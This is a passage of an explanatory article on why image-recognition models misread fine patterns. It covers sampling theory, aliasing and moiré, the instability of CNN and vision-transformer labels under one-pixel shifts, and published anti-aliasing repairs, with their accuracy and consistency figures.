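# Why image-recognition models misread fine patterns, textures and resized images

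## How images are sampled and how vision models read them

An image-recognition model is a program that takes a picture, stored as a grid of numbers, and returns a label such as "zebra" or a description in words. Engineers train it on many example pictures by adjusting its internal numbers, called weights, until its answers match the correct ones. Models that do very well on standard object-recognition tests still make repeatable errors on pictures with fine stripes, grids, textures or faint detail, often where a person sees nothing odd.

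Some of these errors occur when a camera, a resizing program or a layer of the model samples the image too coarsely, creating a pattern that was not in the scene. Others occur because the model has learned to rely on detail that people ignore, even though the image is intact. Telling the two apart requires some sampling theory, which engineers first developed for telegraphs and telephones.

### Spatial frequency

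Along a row of pixels in a photograph, brightness hardly changes across clear sky but rises and falls at a steady rate across a picket fence. That rate is the spatial frequency, measured in cycles per pixel. Stripes that repeat every 10 pixels have a spatial frequency of 0.1. Columns that alternate between black and white, one pixel each, have a spatial frequency of 0.5, the highest a pixel grid can represent.

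The idea is not confined to striped pictures. Any digital image is a sum of smooth waves, each with its own direction, frequency, strength and position. This is its Fourier decomposition:

I(x, y) = Σₖ Aₖ cos(2π(uₖx + vₖy) + φₖ)

Here I(x, y) is the brightness at column x and row y. Wave k has strength Aₖ and runs at uₖ cycles per pixel across and vₖ cycles per pixel down, and its phase φₖ sets where the crests fall. The discrete Fourier transform calculates the strengths and phases from the pixels, and adding the waves together restores the picture exactly. *Fourier transform*, an online introduction for students of image processing, builds a toy image from three waves and notes that ordinary images need many more. Roughly, the low frequencies hold the broad layout of light and dark, and the high ones hold edges, hair and weave. Even a wide stripe contains high frequencies if it has a hard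 edge, because only high-frequency waves can add up to a sudden jump in brightness.

### The sampling theorem and the folding rule

Shannon (1949), in *Communication in the Presence of Noise*, stated that if a signal contains no frequency higher than W, its values at points spaced 1/(2W) apart determine it completely. Engineers still use his form of the theorem, though he noted that mathematicians already knew the result. His intuitive reason was that such a signal cannot change much in less than half a cycle of its highest frequency, so two samples per cycle are enough to capture it. Shannon wrote about signals in time, but the theorem also applies to each direction of an image.

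The Nyquist limit is half the sampling rate, so with one sample per pixel it is 0.5 cycles per pixel. Discarding every second pixel, the simplest kind of downsampling, lowers the limit to 0.25 cycles per original pixel. A wave above the limit appears in the samples as a lower-frequency wave, an effect called aliasing.

One can work out in advance which slower wave it will be. Penn State's *Folding Diagram for Aliasing Calculations*, a handout for engineering students, gives the general recipe: subtract from the frequency the nearest whole multiple of the sampling rate, and ignore the sign. For an image downsampled by a factor s, this becomes the folding rule. A frequency of f cycles per pixel appears at

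|fs − round(fs)| cycles per new sample.

Stripes with a period of 2.5 pixels have f = 0.4, so downsampling by 2 gives fs = 0.8. The nearest whole number is 1, so the stripes appear at 0.2 cycles per new sample. That is one cycle every 5 samples, or every 10 original pixels, which makes the false stripes four times as wide as the real ones. If the brightness follows a cosine that starts at its peak, the remaining pixels have the values 1, 0.31, −0.81, −0.81, 0.31 and then 1 again, which trace one cycle of the slower wave.

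Real stripes with a period of 10 pixels would have produced exactly the same values. So after downsampling, no later step can determine from these samples which of the two patterns was in the picture, however sophisticated or well trained it is.

False stripes can also move in the opposite direction to the real ones. In the lecture slides *Sampling and Aliasing*, Hasegawa-Johnson shows that a frequency between half the sampling rate and the full rate appears after sampling with its phase reversed. For the stripes above, shifting the pattern one pixel to the right moves the false stripe four original pixels to the left. A pattern's position relative to the sampling grid, called its grid phase, can have an even larger effect. Columns that alternate between black and white have f = 0.5, and downsampling by 2 folds them to a frequency of zero. This produces a flat area that is all black if the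 grid lands on the black columns and all white if it lands on the white ones.

In two dimensions, the rule applies horizontally and vertically separately, and a diagonal pattern can come out leaning the wrong way. *Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* (2022) shows an example in which diagonals running from bottom left to top right reverse direction on a grid of 16 by 16 samples. This happens when folding flips the sign of the wave's frequency in one direction but not the other.

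### Anti-aliasing filters and moiré

The standard remedy is to blur the image before discarding pixels. This blur, called an anti-aliasing filter, removes the frequencies the new grid cannot represent. A very simple one replaces each pixel with a weighted average of itself (weight 1/2) and its two neighbours (1/4 each), which multiplies the strength of a wave of f cycles per pixel by (1 + cos 2πf)/2. The stripes at 0.4 cycles per pixel drop to about 10 per cent of their contrast, and the false stripe they cause almost vanishes. Genuine stripes with a period of 10 pixels keep about 90 per cent of their contrast.

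The filter turns the fine stripes into nearly uniform grey, so anyone who looks at the small copy cannot tell that the surface was striped. But it also keeps the small copy from showing broad stripes that the scene never contained.

*Faithful, Interpretable Chest X-ray Diagnosis with Artifact-free B-cos Networks* (2025) uses a nearly ideal filter. To shrink an image or an internal map by a factor d, its method computes the Fourier transform, sets every frequency above the new grid's limit of 1/(2d) cycles per pixel to zero, and transforms back. A hard cut leaves ripples beside sharp edges, so the method also tapers the frequencies that remain. Engineers usually replace the ideal filter with a Gaussian blur to save computation, as Vasconcelos, Larochelle and colleagues note in *An Effective Anti-Aliasing Approach for Residual Networks* (2020). A gentle blur lets through a little detail above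 the limit and weakens some detail below it that the new grid could have kept. The three-pixel average above has the same fault, since it halves the amplitude of a wave exactly at the new limit.

Applying the same blur to the whole picture can also smear detail that should stay sharp. In *Delving Deeper into Anti-aliasing in ConvNets*, Zou, Xiao and colleagues (2020) show a picture with speckled noise in the background and a cleaner object in front. A blur strong enough for the speckle smears the object's edges. The paper instead uses a small learned module to vary the filter's strength from place to place.

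Moiré is the most familiar form of aliasing. When one fine mesh lies over another with slightly different spacing, broad bands appear that are in neither mesh. The frequency of the bands is the difference between the frequencies of the two meshes. In image sampling, the sampling grid acts as one of the meshes. Downsampling by 2 takes 0.5 samples per pixel, and the stripes in the example have 0.4 cycles per pixel. The difference is 0.1 cycles per pixel, which gives the same 10-pixel bands as the folding rule. In a badly shrunk photograph of a brick wall, an example used by Vasconcelos and colleagues, the rows of bricks and the rows of pixels interact to produce ripples.

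### Where an image is sampled on its way through a model

The camera takes the first samples when its sensor records a continuous pattern of light at a fixed grid of points. Many cameras have a thin optical filter in front of the sensor that blurs the image slightly to reduce moiré, the false patterns that appear when detail is too fine for the grid. Course slides from the University of Washington discuss the camera maker Sigma, which left the filter out to get sharper pictures. The extra detail may not match anything in the scene. Once moiré is in the file, later software processes it as part of the picture.

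**Resizing** comes next. It is part of preprocessing, along with the cropping and padding that software applies before the model receives the image. *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?* (Azulay and Weiss, 2018) examined classifiers that typically expect an input of 224 by 224 pixels. A photograph 4,000 pixels wide must shrink by a factor of about 18 to fit, which puts the Nyquist limit at about 1/36 of a cycle per original pixel. Any pattern that repeats more often than about every 36 pixels will either blur away or turn into a false, coarser pattern, depending on the filter the resizing program uses. This step can sample the image more coarsely than any single layer inside the model.

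**The layers of a convolutional network (CNN)** sample the image again several times. A CNN slides small learned filters over the image. At each position, a filter multiplies the pixels under it by its weights and adds up the products. The results form a new grid, called a feature map, which records how strongly the filter responded at each position. The next layer runs its own filters over the previous layer's feature maps. Early filters respond to edges and spots of colour, and later ones respond to parts of objects. At the end, the network usually averages each map into a single number and uses these numbers to compute scores for the possible labels.

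A CNN moves some of its filters by more than one pixel at a time, which saves computation and lets later filters cover more of the picture. The size of this step is called the stride, and a stride of 2 keeps half the samples in each direction. Strides multiply through the network. Azulay and Weiss give a total factor of 60 for InceptionResNetV2, one of the CNNs they tested. They say these strides are why CNNs tend to change a label when the picture moves by one pixel.

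Many CNNs also shrink their feature maps by max-pooling, which keeps the largest value in each small block. Zou and colleagues give an example with a row of zeros and ones. Max-pooling 001100110011 in pairs gives 010101. If the same pattern starts one place later, as 011001100110, the result is 111111, so the pattern disappears just because it shifted relative to the pooling grid.

*Aliasing is a Driver of Adversarial Attacks* lists the ReLU as a third operation in CNNs that can cause aliasing, along with strides and pooling. The ReLU is a step between layers that replaces every negative number with zero. Cutting off the lower half of a smooth wave leaves sharp corners, which contain high frequencies that the wave did not have before. If those are above the highest frequency the map can hold, they fold immediately. A convolution with a stride of 1 cannot cause this, since it only strengthens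 or weakens waves that are already there.

The evidence is mixed on whether training teaches networks to prevent aliasing. A network can learn filters that blur, and training should favor them if blurring helps it give right answers. But *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* (2021) found that an image classifier still let aliasing happen in its intermediate layers, although it could in principle have formed anti-aliasing filters. Vasconcelos and colleagues found another obstacle in ResNets, a widely used family of CNNs in which shortcut connections carry a map past a group of layers. When a shortcut has to downsample, its filter usually can't blur because it is only one pixel wide.

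They then put fixed blurs into a 50-layer ResNet and measured its accuracy on ImageNet, the standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. Without any blur, the network labelled 76.49 per cent of the pictures correctly. A three-pixel blur after the downsampling shortcuts raised accuracy to 77.15 per cent. The same blur after every convolution lowered it to 73.91 per cent, and a seven-pixel blur in the same places lowered it to 68.00 per cent. The networks therefore lose some accuracy to aliasing, but they also rely heavily on fine detail, and a filter that removes too much of it lowers accuracy more than the aliasing did.

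**The patches of a vision transformer (ViT)** also form a sampling grid. A ViT cuts the image into square patches, often 16 by 16 pixels, and turns each patch into a list of numbers called a token. Its layers then compare every token with every other and use the results to update each one, a process called attention. To compute each number in a token, the model multiplies the patch's pixels by a set of weights, called a filter, and adds up the products. This step, called patch embedding, uses the same filters for every patch, so it is a convolution whose stride equals the patch size. With 16-pixel patches, each filter's output is sampled once every 16 pixels, so its Nyquist limit is 1/32 of a cycle per pixel. The stripes with a period of 2.5 pixels fold to 0.4 cycles per patch, and each filter's response to them rises and falls every 40 pixels.

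*Blending Anti-Aliasing into Vision Transformer* (2021) and *When Semantic Segmentation Meets Frequency Aliasing* (2024) both treat patch embedding as a source of aliasing for this reason. According to the 2024 paper, smaller or overlapping patches sample more finely and tend to improve performance, but the amount of computation grows with the square of the sampling rate. *Alias-Free ViT* (2025) keeps the coarse grid but changes how the model produces it. It starts from a transformer whose patch embedding is a short stack of strided convolutions, sets their stride to 1, and then shrinks the feature maps with a Fourier filter.

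A ViT can register detail finer than 32 pixels. A colour patch of 16 by 16 pixels contains 768 numbers, and a token can hold just as many. One filter's output, sampled every 16 pixels, is highly ambiguous about fine stripes, but hundreds of filters, each tuned to a different pattern within the patch, may together preserve nearly everything. The same holds for CNNs. *How Convolutional Neural Networks Deal with Aliasing* tested whether CNNs could distinguish waves of different frequencies, and found that redundancy between channels, the parallel feature maps of one layer, was important to their success. Aliasing in a single channel may therefore affect the model's answers, but whether it does has to be measured. Plain downsampling of a photograph does more damage, because it leaves only one copy of the picture, with no extra channels to preserve the lost detail.

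A **vision-language model (VLM)** joins a language model, a program that produces text, to an image encoder, commonly a ViT. It inherits all the sampling described above but adds no new kind. The encoder turns the picture into tokens, a small connecting network converts them to the format of the language model's word tokens, and the language model writes its answer from both sets of tokens. In this design the language model never receives the pixels. If resizing or patch embedding has merged two different patterns into one, the language model can describe only the merged version, though its description can still be very fluent.

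### Errors of sampling and errors of weighting

Coarse sampling cannot explain every error. An adversarial perturbation is a small change to an image, often too faint for a person to notice, computed to make a model answer wrongly. The attacker works out how the model's score responds to each pixel, then changes the pixel values slightly to push the model toward a wrong answer. Azulay and Weiss contrast this search with their own one-pixel shift, which they chose in advance and applied to every image. A perturbation can pass through every sampling step intact and still change the answer, because the model responds to differences that a person would never notice.

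An object's shape is its outline and the arrangement of its large parts. Its texture is the fine, repeating pattern of its surface, such as fur, bark or knitting, which looks much the same in any small patch. People name most objects by their shape. Researchers disagree about how far image models rely on texture instead, but a model that did so would make mistakes even on perfectly sampled pictures.

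Suppose a model mislabels a photograph of a woven chair. Resizing may have turned the weave into broad bands, making the label reasonable for the image the model received. Or the weave may have survived resizing, but the model had learned from its examples to associate weave with baskets. Blurring the photograph removes both the aliased bands and the weave, so it could correct the label in either case and wouldn't identify the cause. Changing the sampling is more informative. False bands change width when the resizing factor changes and can jump when the picture moves by a pixel, while a learned association between weave and baskets should hold steady as long as the weave stays below the Nyquist limit.

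Even this test is imperfect, because a model can learn from its own sampling errors. If all training pictures pass through the same resizing step and the same strides, a given material produces the same false pattern every time, and the model can use that pattern as a clue. Vasconcelos and colleagues suggest that later layers of a CNN may come to depend on the presence or absence of aliasing artefacts. Such a model would do well on test pictures prepared in the same way but fail on pictures of another size or compression format.

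## Labels that change when the image shifts by one pixel

A CNN often gives different labels to a photograph and a copy moved sideways by one pixel, though hardly anyone could tell the two apart. Azulay and Weiss tested six CNNs pretrained on ImageNet, giving each network 1,000 randomly chosen ImageNet photographs before and after a change of one pixel. The label changed for between 5 and almost 30 per cent of the photographs, depending on the network and on how they had prepared the pictures.

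### Four ways to change an image by one pixel

The crop protocol, the first method, follows the way engineers usually prepare training pictures. Azulay and Weiss cut a random square out of the photograph, resized it to 224 by 224 pixels, and made a second version by moving the square one pixel diagonally. In the embedding protocol, they shrank the whole photograph until its shorter side measured 100 pixels, placed it at a random spot on a black canvas of 224 by 224 pixels, and then moved it by one pixel. In a variant, they filled the canvas with colours averaged from nearby parts of the photograph instead of black. In the last protocol, they kept the small photograph in the same place on the black canvas but enlarged it by one pixel, for example from 100 by 100 to 101 by 101.

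Three of the networks came from Keras and three from PyTorch, two software libraries that offer trained models for download. For five of the six networks, the table shows the share of photographs whose label changed after a one-pixel shift.

| Network | Crop | Small photograph on black |
|---|---|---|
| VGG16 (PyTorch) | 6.2% | 18% |
| VGG16 (Keras) | 5% | 11% |
| ResNet50 (PyTorch) | 6.1% | 20% |
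| ResNet50 (Keras) | 14% | 29% |
| DenseNet121 (PyTorch) | 6.8% | 19% |

The two ResNet50 networks share a design but were trained separately, and on crops the Keras version changed its label more than twice as often as the other. So how often the label changes depends on the particular trained network as well as its architecture.

A label can flip because two labels were almost tied, so Azulay and Weiss also measured how much the probability of the top label changed. For the PyTorch ResNet50, it changed by an average of 4 percentage points for crops and 8.6 points for small photographs on a black background. Those averages are too large for near-ties to explain all the label changes.

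### Is the black frame to blame?

Nobody had trained these networks on small photographs in black frames, so the high rates may show only that CNNs handle strange pictures badly.

Azulay and Weiss reply that a fully shift-invariant system gives the same answer to any pattern and its shifted copy, however odd the pattern, while a partially invariant system does so only for patterns that resemble its training examples. Failures on odd pictures are therefore enough to refute many researchers' assumption that the design of CNNs makes them fully invariant.

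The researchers also tested whether the frame around the embedded photograph caused the instability. When they enlarged the photograph, the instability fell. At close to 220 pixels, a one-pixel change altered the label about 10 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent at 100 pixels for the more modern networks.

Azulay and Weiss also ran a test using only crops, without the black frame. They scored each photograph by how closely it resembled its ten nearest neighbours in the training set, comparing the features that ResNet50 computes just before it assigns a label. The chance of a label change was close to zero for the most typical photographs and approached 30 per cent for the least typical. This is better evidence than the black-frame figures because every picture had gone through ordinary preparation, with nothing artificial about it.

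Photographers' habits partly determine which photographs are typical. Almost all the ImageNet pictures of Tibetan terriers, for example, are close-ups with the dog's face in the middle. A network can label all of them correctly while being stable only for faces of roughly that size and position, which excludes a terrier in the distance among other objects. Less typical pictures also tend to get less confident labels, which flip more easily, but typicality predicted instability better than the network's confidence did. The average rate of label changes on well-framed test photographs is therefore a poor guide to the rate for a fixed camera that captures small objects near the edge of the frame.

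### Why convolution does not prevent it

A convolution applies the same filter at every position, so when the image shifts, the feature map shifts with it. Many CNNs end by averaging each feature map, and the shift doesn't change that average because the same numbers are only in different places. Such a CNN would give a pattern the same label wherever it appeared, as long as every layer had a stride of 1 and nothing left the frame.

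Azulay and Weiss built a network without strides for CIFAR-10, a set of 32-by-32-pixel pictures in ten classes. It was perfectly stable and, at about 80 per cent, as accurate as a version with strides. Such a network would need too much computation for full-size photographs.

The argument fails when the stride is larger than 1. Suppose a filter responds only when an eye sits exactly at its centre. With a stride of 2, the network evaluates the filter only at even positions. The map contains a response if the eye is at an even position, but is empty if the eye then moves by one pixel, so the average depends on where the eye is. Exact stability holds only for shifts by a whole multiple of the total stride. InceptionResNetV2 has a total stride of 60, so it is exactly stable for only one in 3,600 of the possible two-dimensional shifts.

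Stability for the other shifts requires a property called shiftability. A feature map is shiftable if one can recover its value at every position from the samples that the stride keeps:

r(x) = Σᵢ B(x − xᵢ) r(xᵢ)

Here r(x) is the filter's response at position x, the xᵢ are the positions that the stride keeps, and B is a fixed interpolation curve. Adding up both sides over all x gives

Σₓ r(x) = K Σᵢ r(xᵢ)

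where K is the sum of the interpolation curve's values. So the total over the kept samples is a fixed fraction of the total over all positions, which does not change when the picture moves. The individual samples may change, but their sum stays the same, and the average at the end of the network needs nothing more. By the sampling theorem, recovery is possible only if the map contains no frequency above the Nyquist limit of the coarser grid. The filter that responds only to a perfectly centred eye fails this test because its map consists of isolated spikes, which are full of high frequencies. A filter that also responds, more weakly, to an eye slightly off centre produces a smoother map and can pass.

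Columns that alternate between black (0) and white (1) show the failure and its remedy in a few numbers. The row is

1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1, 0.

A stride of 2 keeps only ones or only zeros, depending on the grid phase, although the true average brightness is 1/2.

If we first blur the row with the weights 1/4, 1/2, 1/4, each white pixel becomes 1/4 · 0 + 1/2 · 1 + 1/4 · 0 = 1/2, and each black pixel becomes 1/4 · 1 + 1/2 · 0 + 1/4 · 1 = 1/2. The whole row is now grey, so the stride keeps 1/2, 1/2, 1/2, 1/2 before and after the shift. The blur removes the stripes, but the result no longer depends on their position.

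Trained networks fit this account. Azulay and Weiss attached simple classifiers to intermediate layers and measured how often a one-pixel shift changed the classifiers' labels. The rate was below 5 per cent for early layers and rose with depth, as the strides accumulated.

### Why blurring is only a partial cure

Steps such as the ReLU add new high frequencies, so a blur at the start of a network does not guarantee that everything after it is shiftable. A strong enough blur would guarantee this if the network had only convolutions.

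Azulay and Weiss give an example with a single bright pixel in a row of seven. They blur the row with the weights 1, 4, 6, 4, 1 and keep every second value. If the bright pixel is fourth in the row, the samples are 0, 4, 4, 0. If it is third, they are 1, 6, 1, 0. Both sets add up to 8, so the blur has worked up to this point. The next step sets every value below 5 to zero, which leaves nothing in the first set and only the 6 in the second, so the totals are now 0 and 6.

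The threshold damages the signal even though it comes after the downsampling and no samples are discarded later. The coarse map's samples represent a smooth curve, and the threshold puts corners in that curve that the samples are too far apart to capture. A stronger blur doesn't solve the problem. Azulay and Weiss construct a similar failure even with an ideal filter, which removes every frequency above the limit.

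Whether this matters in a real network depends on its learned weights, so it has to be measured. Azulay and Weiss repeated their tests on CNNs that already had blurs before their strides. A one-pixel shift still changed the label about 15 per cent of the time on small embedded photographs, and the rate reached 20 per cent on atypical crops.

### Why training on shifted images does not close the gap

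Engineers often train networks with data augmentation, which means randomly altering the training pictures so that the network learns to ignore such changes. All six networks had trained on random crops, so each was as likely to receive a training picture as a copy of it shifted by one pixel.

Training adjusts a network's weights until it labels the training pictures correctly. This doesn't require the network to be stable in general, so it can end up stable only for those pictures and similar ones. Azulay and Weiss tested this on CIFAR-10 by training one network on pictures they had shrunk and placed at different positions on a black background, and another on pictures they had enlarged and cropped. Each network became more stable mainly for the kind of alteration it had trained on.

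In *Truly shift-invariant convolutional neural networks*, Chaman and Dokmanić (2020) turned the CIFAR-10 test pictures upside down. A network trained on shifted pictures had a shift consistency of 97.8 per cent on the upright pictures and 84.9 per cent on the inverted ones. Much of the tolerance to shifts that it had learned from upright objects did not apply to inverted ones.

Training can also weaken a good filter. In *Making Convolutional Networks Shift-Invariant Again*, Zhang (2019) put fixed five-pixel blurs into a CIFAR-10 network and measured a shift consistency of 98.4 per cent. When he let training adjust the same blurs, accuracy held steady but consistency fell to 97.3 per cent.

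### Blurring before the stride

Engineers had long known that averaging before downsampling reduces aliasing, but max-pooling gave better accuracy, and they treated the two as alternatives. Zhang's main contribution was to show how to combine them. Max-pooling takes the maximum of a block at every position and then discards some of the results. Only the second step harms stability, so Zhang added a blur just before it.

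Max-pooling turns the repeating row 0, 0, 1, 1 into either 0, 1, 0, 1 or 1, 1, 1, 1, depending on where sampling starts. Taking the maximum of each neighbouring pair at every position gives 0, 1, 1, 1, repeated. Applying the 1/4, 1/2, 1/4 blur before keeping every second value gives either 0.5, 1, 0.5, 1 or 0.75, 0.75, 0.75, 0.75. The two outputs still differ at individual positions, but both now average 0.75. Similarly, for a convolution with a stride of 2, Zhang runs the convolution with a stride of 1, applies the ReLU, blurs, and only then discards samples.

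Zhang measured shift consistency on ImageNet by cutting two crops at random offsets from a larger picture and checking whether their labels agreed. The offsets can differ by many pixels, so his percentages are not comparable with Azulay and Weiss's one-pixel rates. Adding a blur made every network he modified more consistent. For a 50-layer ResNet, a five-pixel blur raised consistency by 2.1 percentage points, while doubling the number of layers raised it by only 0.6. Accuracy also rose, which surprised him because blurring removes information.

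The learned module of Zou and colleagues calculates a separate small filter for each position and each of eight groups of channels, instead of applying one fixed blur. Each filter's weights must be positive and add up to 1, so the filter can only average neighbouring values or leave them as they are. In practice, the module blurs busy regions such as background trees more strongly than smooth ones.

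In a 101-layer ResNet, a fixed five-pixel blur raised consistency from 90.6 to 91.8 per cent but left accuracy at 77.7 per cent. An adaptive filter of the same size reached 92.2 per cent consistency and 78.6 per cent accuracy. The adaptive filter also helped a network that draws boxes around objects. Zou and colleagues ran the network on two overlapping crops of the same picture and measured the share of boxes that matched almost exactly. It was 65.1 per cent without a blur, 68.8 per cent with a fixed blur and 69.8 per cent with the adaptive filter.

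Neither method guarantees anything, because the ReLU that follows can still turn a small difference between samples into a large one.

### Choosing the grid instead of blurring

Chaman and Dokmanić left the high frequencies in place and changed which samples the network keeps. With a stride of 2, there are four possible grids of samples, starting from an even or odd row and an even or odd column. A standard network always keeps the same grid, so if the image shifts by one pixel, the pixels that were on that grid move to another and the network keeps different values.

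Adaptive polyphase sampling sums the squared values on each of the four grids and keeps the grid with the largest sum. After a shift, the four grids hold the same sets of values in a different order, so the method picks the same set again. The samples are then identical apart from their position, leaving a ReLU no difference in values to magnify. The method is perfectly consistent even in an untrained network.

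This method keeps the label stable but does not prevent aliasing. In the alternating columns example, the grid of white pixels has the larger sum, so the method outputs solid white however the stripes are shifted. The stripes still become a flat area, and its brightness is wrong. Chaman and Dokmanić acknowledge that aliasing remains and suggest adding a mild blur to improve accuracy.

The guarantee covers only cyclic shifts by whole pixels. In a cyclic shift, pixels that leave one edge come back at the opposite edge, so nothing is lost. But when a camera moves, part of the scene leaves the frame and something new enters. These differences begin at the border and spread inward from layer to layer, which can change the label even in a network that never downsamples.

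On CIFAR-10, with ordinary shifts of up to three pixels, the method raised the consistency of an 18-layer ResNet from 90.8 to 95.1 per cent. A plain five-pixel blur did equally well, and using both gave 96.3 per cent. With realistic shifts, the method therefore loses most of its advantage over blurring in that network.

### Removing the aliasing itself

In practice, shifts are also rarely a whole number of pixels. A slight camera movement may shift the scene across the sensor by half a pixel or any other fraction, and then none of the four grids contains the earlier values.

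In *Alias-Free Convnets*, Michaeli, Michaeli and Soudry (2023) tested adaptive polyphase sampling on ConvNeXt, a CNN design from 2022. The method made the model almost perfectly consistent for whole-pixel cyclic shifts, but for half-pixel shifts consistency rose only from 92.0 to 93.2 per cent.

Their own solution replaces the step that creates unlimited high frequencies. In ConvNeXt this is the GELU, a smoother relative of the ReLU. They substitute a polynomial of degree 2, whose effect on frequencies has a strict limit. Squaring a wave, for example, gives

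cos²(2πfx) = 1/2 + 1/2 cos(2π · 2f · x)

which is a constant plus a wave of twice the frequency. A polynomial of degree d can multiply the highest frequency by d at most. So the network can interpolate its feature map to a finer grid, apply the polynomial there, filter out the new high frequencies and return to the original grid.

If the activation function squares its input, a grid 1.5 times as fine is enough in theory. The original map contains frequencies up to 0.5 cycles per original sample, and squaring extends them to 1. The finer grid has a limit of 0.75, so frequencies between 0.75 and 1 fold back to between 0.5 and 0.75, and the filter removes that whole band. A ReLU or a GELU creates new frequencies with no upper bound, so no grid is fine enough to represent them all.

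Michaeli and colleagues also replaced every blur before a stride with an ideal Fourier filter and changed a normalization step that had rescaled each position separately. The resulting network's labels were 100 per cent consistent under whole-pixel and half-pixel cyclic shifts.

Adding the Fourier filters lowered accuracy from 81.8 to 79.0 per cent, which illustrates how much networks depend on fine detail. The first stride in ConvNeXt follows a plain convolution, so a filter there has the same effect as blurring the photograph. When Michaeli and colleagues put a polynomial step before that filter, accuracy rose again to 81.5 per cent. This may be because squaring a stripe pattern produces a constant term, which survives the filter and can still show that fine stripes were present after the stripes are gone.

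Even this guarantee holds only for cyclic shifts, and for fractions of a pixel it also assumes that the image contains no aliasing when it enters the network. If the camera has already produced moiré, moving the scene by half a pixel produces an image that is not a shifted copy of the first.

Michaeli and colleagues note that some real shifts are nearly cyclic, such as an object moving over a plain background or the rotation of a 360-degree camera. No design can guarantee stability for every ordinary shift, because the object may leave the frame. The researchers also tested ordinary shifts of up to 10 pixels, counting a photograph as correct only if the network labelled it correctly at every position. The alias-free network beat the standard one by 2.9 percentage points and the one using adaptive polyphase sampling by 2 points.

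This stability is expensive. Training took 418 hours instead of 84, and labelling a picture took more than six times as long.

### Vision transformers

ViTs need a different treatment because attention is also sensitive to shifts. An ordinary ViT adds numbers to each token to encode its position in the image. Shifting the image by less than a patch also changes the content of every patch, which changes the comparisons between tokens.

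*Alias-Free ViT* (2025) starts from XCiT, a transformer in which attention compares channels instead of tokens. For each pair of channels, the model multiplies their values at every position and adds up the products. A shift moves both channels together, so the sum stays the same. This also holds for shifts of a fraction of a pixel, by a standard result in Fourier analysis. The model uses these sums as weights to mix the channels in the same way at every position. Michaeli and Soudry, who designed the model, also removed the position codes and surrounded each GELU activation function with interpolation and filtering. They kept the GELU because a polynomial lowered accuracy too much. As a result, consistency is not exact, though it is above 99 per cent in the larger of their two models.

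The table sets out the main ImageNet results for all five repairs, with the unmodified network's score first in each pair.

| Repair | Network | Accuracy (%) | Shift consistency (%) | Shifts tested | Shifts guaranteed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five-pixel blur (Zhang) | ResNet-50 | 76.2 → 77.0 | 89.2 → 91.3 | ordinary, whole-pixel | none |
| Adaptive three-pixel filters (Zou and colleagues) | ResNet-101 | 77.7 → 79.0 | 90.6 → 91.8 | ordinary, whole-pixel | none |
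| Adaptive polyphase sampling (Chaman and Dokmanić) | ResNet-18 | 64.9 → 67.1 | 80.4 → 100 | cyclic, whole-pixel | cyclic, whole-pixel |
| Polynomial steps and Fourier filters (Michaeli and colleagues) | ConvNeXt | 82.1 → 81.0 | 94.8 → 100 | cyclic, whole-pixel | cyclic, whole-pixel and sub-pixel |
| Same repair | ConvNeXt | 82.1 → 81.0 | 92.0 → 100 | cyclic, half-pixel | cyclic, whole-pixel and sub-pixel |
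| *Alias-Free ViT* | XCiT-Small | 82.0 → 81.8 | 91.4 → 99.5 | cyclic, whole-pixel | none exactly |
| Same repair | XCiT-Small | 82.0 → 81.8 | 89.8 → 99.4 | cyclic, half-pixel | none exactly |

The rows differ in network, training and test, so a higher figure does not necessarily mean a better repair. The ResNet-18 scores, for instance, are low partly because that network was trained without shifted pictures.

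*Alias-Free ViT* also compares its model with three other transformers (a standard ViT, Swin and CvT) on more realistic shifts of up to 6 pixels. The standard ViT lost the most accuracy when the crop moved by whole pixels, but it did better than Swin, CvT and the unmodified XCiT when the image moved by fractions of a pixel. The alias-free model did best in both tests, though training it took 487 hours, compared with 69 for the unmodified XCiT.

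The results from 2018 to 2023 are dated, and even the transformers in the 2025 comparison are designs from 2020 and 2021, with 20 to 86 million adjustable weights. The percentages from these studies can't be assumed to hold for the image encoders of current vision-language models, which usually train on far more varied pictures. If stability depends on similarity to the training set, as Azulay and Weiss argue, such training should make an encoder stable on a wider range of pictures, though not on all of them.

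### Corrupted and unfamiliar images

Anti-aliasing might also help when test pictures differ from the training pictures in other ways. Zhang tried his anti-aliased ResNet-50 on ImageNet-C, a set of ImageNet photographs with 15 kinds of artificial damage, including noise, fog, pixelation and JPEG compression. The average error fell from 60.6 to 58.1 per cent. It fell most for fine-grained damage such as pixelation, where it dropped from 55.2 to 50.8 per cent. With motion blur, the error rose very slightly.

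These gains do not prove that aliasing caused the errors, because a blur inside the network also averages away noise and changes how training adjusts the weights. In *Impact of Aliasing on Generalization in Deep Convolutional Networks* (2021), Vasconcelos, Romijnders and colleagues tried to separate these effects by choosing more carefully where to blur.

Vasconcelos and colleagues reasoned that high frequencies do no harm until the next stride, so Zhang's blur, which directly follows the ReLU, can discard useful detail too early. Only the layers between the last step that can introduce high frequencies and the stride can prevent aliasing. The team inserted fixed blurs where those layers cannot learn to blur, as in the one-pixel shortcuts of a ResNet. They report better results than Zhang's on both clean and altered pictures, with fewer and smaller blurs. Adding blurs where the theory did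 not call for them made performance worse. This supports the view that aliasing matters, because if smoothing helped in general, those extra blurs should have helped too.

Their best results combined the blurs with data augmentation. The combination improved on the ordinary network for all 15 kinds of damage and beat the leading rival method on nine of them. It also labelled 78.8 per cent of undamaged ImageNet photographs correctly, against 76.1 per cent for the rival. But the rival used a different kind of augmentation, so this comparison is weak evidence about the effect of the blurs alone.

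Augmentation alone made the network more robust mainly to low-frequency disturbances, and less robust to middle- and high-frequency ones. Combining augmentation with the blurs improved robustness at all frequencies. Vasconcelos and colleagues expected this, because aliasing moves fine detail into lower frequencies and can corrupt features at any scale. But an improved average does not show which individual errors aliasing caused.

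Image damage can also make models more sensitive to shifts. Michaeli and colleagues moved damaged images from ImageNet-C by fractions of a pixel and looked for the shift that reduced accuracy most. The standard ConvNeXt and the version with adaptive polyphase sampling lost more accuracy to shifting as the damage grew more severe. The alias-free network also became less accurate on damaged images, but shifting them did not reduce its accuracy further.

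## Images altered by the camera or by resizing

The camera and the resizing program each sample a photograph before a network receives it. If either changes what the picture shows, the network can label the altered picture correctly and still be wrong about the scene. Such changes can be deliberate attacks, but they also happen when two software libraries shrink pictures differently, or when someone photographs a screen or a finely woven shirt.

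### Resizing as a weighted sum

A resizing program calculates each pixel of the small image as a weighted sum of pixels in the large one. The weights depend on the method and the two image sizes but not on what is in the picture, so resizing is a linear map. When a row of eight pixels shrinks to two, the map is

d = L s

where s is the list of eight old values, d is the list of two new ones, and L is a table of weights with two rows and eight columns.

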